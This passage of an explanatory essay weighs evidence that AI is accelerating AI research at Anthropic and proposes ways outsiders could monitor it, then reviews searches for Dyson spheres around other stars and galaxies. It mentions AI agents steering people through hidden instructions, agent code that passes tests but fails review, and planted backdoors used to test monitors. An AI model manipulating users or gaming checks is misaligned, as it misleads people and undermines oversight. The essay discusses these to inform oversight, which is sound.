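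People who know the evidence in detail can still disagree about what it means. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In early November the company told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it already had.

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer problems. METR also thinks growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive by comparison. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

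Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what is driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. His point is reasonable, and it means that the evidence outsiders most want to see is also the most dangerous to publish.

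### Why the measures disagree

Unreleased models explain part of the difference. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in pace. Including the internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October.

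If the delay before release were constant, outsiders would see the whole acceleration, but would see it late. If Anthropic sped up in October 2025 and released every model six months after finishing it, outsiders in October 2026 would have seen only six months of faster progress, and they might mistake it for luck. If the company held its best models back for longer and longer, the public record might show no acceleration at all.

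The Epoch index also tracks the best model from any company, so a single company can speed up for some time without changing the trend at the frontier, for example while catching up with a rival. METR compares Anthropic with its own past and starts from a different date, so both measurements could be correct.

Counts of code and agents measure the work that goes into research, whereas benchmarks test the resulting models. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold increase in Anthropic's code output implies about the speed of its research. In the discussion of Kwa's model, a reader considered a company where people originally spend half their time coding and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, the company could only double its code output, because the other work would then fill everybody's day.

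An eightfold increase therefore means the amount of other work per line of code has fallen. Perhaps Claude does some of that work too, or perhaps programmers now write code they once wouldn't have bothered with. As an example of the latter, one commenter said that developers can test more product ideas now that code is easier to produce, but they find good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his model.

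### Can people judge their own speed?

Anthropic's staff report much larger productivity gains than METR found for the company. In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff estimated that their output was about four times as high with Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. In October, employees who used the best internal model reported that they were around 12 times as productive on average. METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence, because staff gave little thought to their answers and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If a little over half of the work were done 12 times as fast and the rest at the same speed as before, the overall pace would double.

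METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also cited its own research on how badly people estimate such gains.

In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial of whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20 per cent.

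The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The trial is poor evidence about AI in late 2026, because the tools have improved greatly since then and the participants knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. But the programmers' error about their speed is still relevant, because there is no obvious reason why better tools would make people better at judging time. One possible explanation for the error is that working with AI takes less effort, and people confuse less effort with less time.

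It can also be hard to judge whether a task is finished. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes giving a few of the trial's tasks to an AI agent, whose code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. Counting passed tests would have overestimated the agent's usefulness.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they thought AI would help most, so the remaining tasks understated its benefits. METR is now looking for better ways to measure how AI accelerates research (*February 2026 progress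 report*, 2026).

METR needed a standard of comparison, so it asked people to work without AI, but fewer agreed as AI became more useful. This is a practical version of the problem Hutter's insiders would have in a world that sped up uniformly.

AI can also influence how people judge research. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which each participant's AI agent had a hidden instruction to favour one option. The participants chose that option 86 per cent of the time. Insiders who use AI to judge whether research is going well may partly be repeating what the AI told them.

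### What researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers measure their expectations, though researchers might notice early signs that benchmarks miss. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Most of those asked gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. Few of them can have had direct evidence, since in 2023 AI could do only very small parts of their work.

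In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. The companies' researchers may know more, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join such a company. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for internal use, out of public view.

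By August 2026 some leaders in the field thought the transition had begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. If METR is right about Anthropic, that moment has arguably passed, but this definition is much weaker than Hutter's or Vinge's. AI that doubled the pace of research once and then had no further effect would satisfy it without producing an explosion.

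The most prominent statement by researchers is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026). It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion driven by software alone is possible. They say productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start one, but are probably approaching it.

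Chan and colleagues estimate how many artificial researchers a company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of tests a model used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would need no more computing power than current models, and that nobody else needs the computers.

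A second calculation estimates how quickly progress would speed up once AI did all the research. Progress accelerates only if the ratio λ/β from the economists' research equation is above 1, and estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

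With the same numbers, the infinite series of doublings takes less than 19 months in total, so the model goes from a tenfold acceleration to a finite-time singularity in under two months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down before the singularity. But an outsider who waited for a tenfold acceleration before believing in an explosion could have very little time left to respond.

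The average value of λ in this calculation is 1.4, although economists usually assume that it is at most 1. This makes little difference, because with λ at 1 and the same ratio, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. The ratio matters much more. For two of the three research areas, its 90 per cent credible interval extends below 1, where progress would slow down instead. Computing power also grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. If so, the true ratio is lower.

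Chan and colleagues say they have no precise definition of when an intelligence explosion starts, and they leave this to future work. This is a serious gap in a plan to detect one, because even with complete data from every company, two observers could disagree about whether a twofold acceleration was the beginning of an explosion or a single improvement in productivity.

### How outsiders could see more

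The simplest proposal is that companies regularly measure and publish how much of their research they have automated. Genewein and colleagues call this a relatively modest measure that might help disproportionately in forecasting AI progress. Anthropic's September figures are the most detailed so far, but they are voluntary and give only averages. An average could hide a line of research in which AI leads every task while people remain involved everywhere else. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report automation levels for each type of task and to flag any such line of research.

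By late November 2026 OpenAI had published agents' success rates for the same types of task, but not their automation levels. On 16 November a California state agency recommended making reports like Anthropic's mandatory. This would make companies easier to compare, since each now chooses its own measures. However, a company might still classify its tasks differently to change a figure it dislikes.

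A second proposal would require companies to report how they use AI internally. Existing rules in California, New York and the European Union mostly concern risks and safety procedures. Chan and colleagues say these rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify what to report. They want to know how companies divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would allow better estimates of λ/β. They also want to know how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient and who supervises the agents.

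Pistillo and colleagues also propose tests of whether people inside the companies can still see what their AI agents are doing. A company could plant flaws in the agents' work, such as code with a hidden back door, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Airports already test their staff this way by projecting images of weapons onto live X-ray screens. AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors like this, but none has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

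Another useful figure would be the time from an agent's action to a human response. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but 2.5 hours passed before OpenAI stopped the run. Large numbers of flags would take far longer, since at 50 reviews a week Anthropic's reviewers would need almost two years for 5,000 flags, although they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

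None of these reports was mandatory by late November. In July, members of the US Congress had introduced several bills on frontier AI, including one that would require companies to publish safety frameworks. Pistillo and colleagues found that existing and proposed rules mostly did not require companies to provide specific information about how much of their AI research they had handed to agents. They recommended that a US government centre for AI standards write a first version of such a requirement.

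A third proposal is to place independent evaluators inside the companies. Chan and colleagues compare this to nuclear regulation, where inspectors work permanently at power stations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman supported the idea. METR's investigation gives some idea of what such evaluators could do, but McCandlish said that it began well before Amodei's commitment and was separate from it. In November, Pistillo and colleagues still described companies and governments as having expressed interest in embedded evaluations.

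Evaluators with long-term access could catch changes that a report every few months would miss, and they could check whether a company was reporting its figures selectively. Their independence would depend on the terms of access, because a company that can limit what evaluators see and remove what they write can also control what the public learns from them. During METR's investigation, for example, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how much computing power it devotes to safety.

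Embedded evaluators would be much like Hutter's outsiders who join the inside world and report back. They could see evidence that the company can't safely publish, but could tell everyone else only what it implies. They would still think at human speed, unlike a person who has merged with a machine, so they too would need software to read most of the agents' work. Planting flaws in that work would be one way to find out how much they were missing.

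## Searches for advanced civilisations beyond Earth

Astronomers on Earth would be complete outsiders to another civilisation's singularity, and they would almost certainly see its aftermath instead of the transition. If each of five million nearby stars had one singularity in ten billion years, and each singularity lasted a century, the chance that any of them is under way in the light now reaching Earth would be only about 5 per cent.

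Searches therefore look for what a completed singularity might leave behind. Theorists disagree about whether that would be conspicuous or invisible.

### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart published his transcension hypothesis in 2012. On Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, he describes advanced intelligence moving into "inner space", meaning ever smaller and denser domains, until it ends in something like a black hole. Civilisations would vanish from view because they would have no reason to spread out.

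Smart allows that some civilisations may stay in ordinary space. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020), he calls these "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare among old civilisations, just as such failures are rare in biological development. The analogy seems weak. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection removed lineages that didn't, but no comparable process is known to have selected civilisations for turning inward. Even if every other civilisation had disappeared from view, one that kept expanding could still be visible.

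Based on the hypothesis, Smart predicts that signs of life on a planet will stop when its civilisation transcends. Living planets should therefore be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where civilisations would be older. Astronomers have not yet confirmed life on any planet outside the solar system, and such scarcity might also occur because exploding stars make the inner galaxy less habitable.

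### Expanding outward

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model the opposite case. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. Civilisations like ours can't arise in space it already holds. The model has three parameters:

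- The power *n* describes how the chance of advanced life grows with time. If life has to pass *n* very unlikely steps, the chance that it has passed them all by time *t* grows as *t*^*n*. From the history of life on Earth, Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle estimate, which means that doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.
- The birth rate sets how common grabby civilisations are. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating today as a typical date for one to begin.
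- The expansion speed comes from the fact that astronomers see no such civilisations.

The main evidence for grabby civilisations, which expand to fill the space around them, is that humans seem to have appeared early. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000, so if advanced life requires many unlikely evolutionary steps (a high *n*), most civilisations should arise long after today. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival by setting a deadline, because a new civilisation can only arise in empty space before others fill it.

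The speed estimate relies on a selection effect. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we could now see any civilisation that began a billion years ago within a billion light years of us. But one that expanded at 90 per cent of the speed of light would already have reached us if it began within 900 million light years, which is 73 per cent of that volume, and humans would probably not be here. We could see it coming only if it began in the remaining 27 per cent. At half the speed of light, the remainder is 87.5 per cent, so seeing none would be much more surprising. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

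A civilisation that began a billion light years away and expanded at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 110 million years after its first light reached us, so the warning would be short only on a cosmic scale. Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

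The model uses the lack of visible alien civilisations to estimate how fast civilisations expand, so the same observation can't also be used to confirm the model. The argument from humanity's earliness doesn't depend on that observation, but it assumes that humanity is a typical civilisation. It also fails if too few long-lived stars have habitable planets, though Hanson and colleagues find that the proportion would have to be very small.

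### Waste heat

Any civilisation, grabby or not, has to get rid of the energy it uses. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) states that the energy a civilisation collects or generates must equal the energy it disposes of. A computer turns almost all its power into heat, and in space that heat can leave only as radiation.

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for infrared radiation from civilisations around other stars. A civilisation might surround its star with a swarm of solar collectors, now called a Dyson sphere. The swarm would dim the starlight and glow in the infrared, most brightly at about 10 micrometres if it was at room temperature. Astronomers could notice it even if its builders had no interest in contact.

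The wavelength of the waste heat depends on the computer's temperature, which the builders could choose. Cooling a computer from 300 to 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) cuts the minimum energy for erasing a bit to a tenth. But each square metre of its surface radiates a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the computer needs far more surface for the same power. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds that small, hot spheres are generally the best use of building material. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that a civilisation more concerned with saving energy would run its computers cold, which would move the heat to submillimetre wavelengths, beyond the reach of infrared searches.

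### Searches of whole galaxies

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, looked for civilisations that use much of a galaxy's starlight. They note that enclosing the Sun in a Dyson sphere would take about 10^17 times the area of our existing solar panels, whereas our most distant probes would have to travel only a few thousand times as far as they have to reach the nearest star. Interstellar travel may therefore come before Dyson spheres, and a civilisation that can travel between stars could fill its galaxy in a short time compared with the galaxy's age.

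The team used data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths and resolved about 100,000 galaxies. They removed artefacts and obvious stars, inspected about 76,000 images by eye, and picked out the 563 reddest objects. No galaxy turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half of it into heat. Those 50 aren't good candidates, because dust heated by young stars also glows in the infrared. One of them, Arp 220, is a well-known galaxy merger.

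In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) set stricter upper limits on the waste heat of 19,617 galaxies by counting all the light at the two longer WISE wavelengths as possible waste heat. The typical limit was 2 to 3 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. They also conclude that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies produce room-temperature waste heat equal to 21 per cent or more of that starlight.

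The 0.016 per cent figure is much less secure. It comes from a standard rule that if none of *N* cases shows an effect, the true rate is probably below 3/*N*. Here *N* is about 18,600, so about 1,000 galaxies in the sample were too bright in the infrared to rule out that much waste heat. Huang and colleagues leave these galaxies out of *N*, but a real host would be among them. They had also removed galaxies with the colours of intense star formation or an active black hole, and they acknowledge that this could remove a real host.

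In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) kept such galaxies and modelled the brightness of each of 129 galaxies at 24 wavelengths, using a mixture of stars, gas, dust, an active black hole and Dyson spheres. Visible light helps to distinguish dust from Dyson spheres because it indicates how much dust the stars should be heating.

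The researchers tested the method by adding artificial swarms of different sizes to the data. In galaxies that form few stars, it could detect swarms that absorbed as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. None of the real galaxies fitted better with a swarm than without one. Because the sample is small, this shows only that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms absorbing a quarter of their starlight.

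These searches all look for fairly warm machinery, but in 2016 Brian Lacki used Planck satellite data to look for galaxies hidden entirely behind very cold screens. According to Curtis and colleagues, his search covered about three million galaxies and found none hidden this way.

### Seven stars

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched closer to Earth, among about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. They kept the stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres and compared them with 220,745 models of stars partly covered by Dyson spheres. About 11,000 stars fitted the models well. The team then rejected stars in nebulae, noisy measurements and images in which objects overlapped, which left seven candidates.

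All seven were M dwarfs, which are small, dim, red stars. Their infrared light matched what would be expected from swarms covering about 7 to 17 per cent of the star. Suazo and colleagues wrote that brightness measurements alone could hardly ever prove that a Dyson sphere exists.

WISE images are blurry at these wavelengths, so a distant galaxy behind a star can look like part of it. Within weeks, Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion reported in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) that three of the seven candidates had radio sources nearby. M dwarfs rarely emit steady, detectable radio waves, but galaxies with active black holes often do. The table also includes results from the James Webb Space Telescope and from *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026), which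 compared the stars' exact positions with the centres of the infrared light (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

| Candidate | Evidence of a background object |
|---|---|
| A | Radio source 4.9 arcseconds away; suggestive |
| B | Radio source 0.4 arcseconds away; strong |
| C | Near-infrared companion 3.6 arcseconds away; strong |
| D | Galaxy about 1 arcsecond away, seen by Webb |
| E | Galaxy about 1 arcsecond away, seen by Webb |
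| F | Marginal |
| G | Radio source 5.0 arcseconds away, found in several surveys |

Webb observations in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) show that the excess infrared from candidates D and E comes from galaxies billions of light years behind the stars. At 15 micrometres, D's star supplies only about 2 per cent of the light. A Dyson sphere would be far too close to its star for Webb to separate the two. The archival check had found nothing obviously wrong with D, so passing that check is weak evidence that a star has no galaxy behind it.

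In the project's third paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the stars themselves look like ordinary M dwarfs. Of the seven candidates, F has the weakest evidence for a background galaxy, but Zackrisson and colleagues think faint, dusty galaxies could explain them all.

The original team had considered this explanation but underestimated it. They put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star at about 12 in a million, which gives two or three coincidences among the roughly 200,000 stars with infrared detections. But some stars may have been in that group only because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared. Across all five million stars, the same chance gives about 60 coincidences. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high, since other steps in the search would have removed many of these cases, but seven coincidences no longer look surprising.

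### What an empty sky rules out

These searches set only loose upper limits on how much energy civilisations use. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. A civilisation in one of the galaxies Huang and colleagues studied could typically use 10^22 times that much without exceeding their limit. *Stellar J-Harvesting* (2026) describes a way to draw power from a star's rotation that would yield about 50,000 times humanity's consumption but would be far too faint for WISE to detect.

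Intelligence may need little power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so ten billion minds with the same needs would use 200 gigawatts, about a hundredth of what humanity uses now. Even if those minds were far more intelligent than humans, no infrared telescope could detect their heat from another star.

A null result can still count strongly against some hypotheses. If one galaxy in ten had a bright swarm, a perfect search of 129 randomly chosen galaxies would find none only about once in 800,000 tries. If one in 10,000 had a swarm, the search would find none 99 per cent of the time. It would always find none if all civilisations had turned inward, if none had survived long enough to build a swarm, or if none had ever existed. We therefore can't tell from the null result whether singularities never happened or happened unseen.

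Huang and colleagues' survey is also poor evidence about grabby civilisations. Hanson and colleagues expect each such civilisation to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so neighbouring galaxies would mostly be either all occupied or all empty. The galaxies in the survey are typically less than 300 million light years away and might all lie in the same gap between civilisations, so surveying nearly 20,000 of them may provide little more evidence than surveying one.

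Other evidence could help find civilisations that use little energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread without producing much waste heat, and favours looking for artefacts, for example in detailed images of the Moon. Hanson and colleagues suggest that if grabby civilisations change their territory only subtly, astronomers might find its borders as long circular arcs across the sky. Even if searches found neither, civilisations that had stayed small or hidden themselves could still exist.

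A confirmed Dyson sphere would not prove that a singularity had happened. If humanity's energy use grew by a steady 3 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about a thousand years, with no rise in the growth rate and no superhuman minds. Astronomers who found a sphere millions of years after it was built would have little chance of telling whether construction had taken a thousand years or ten.
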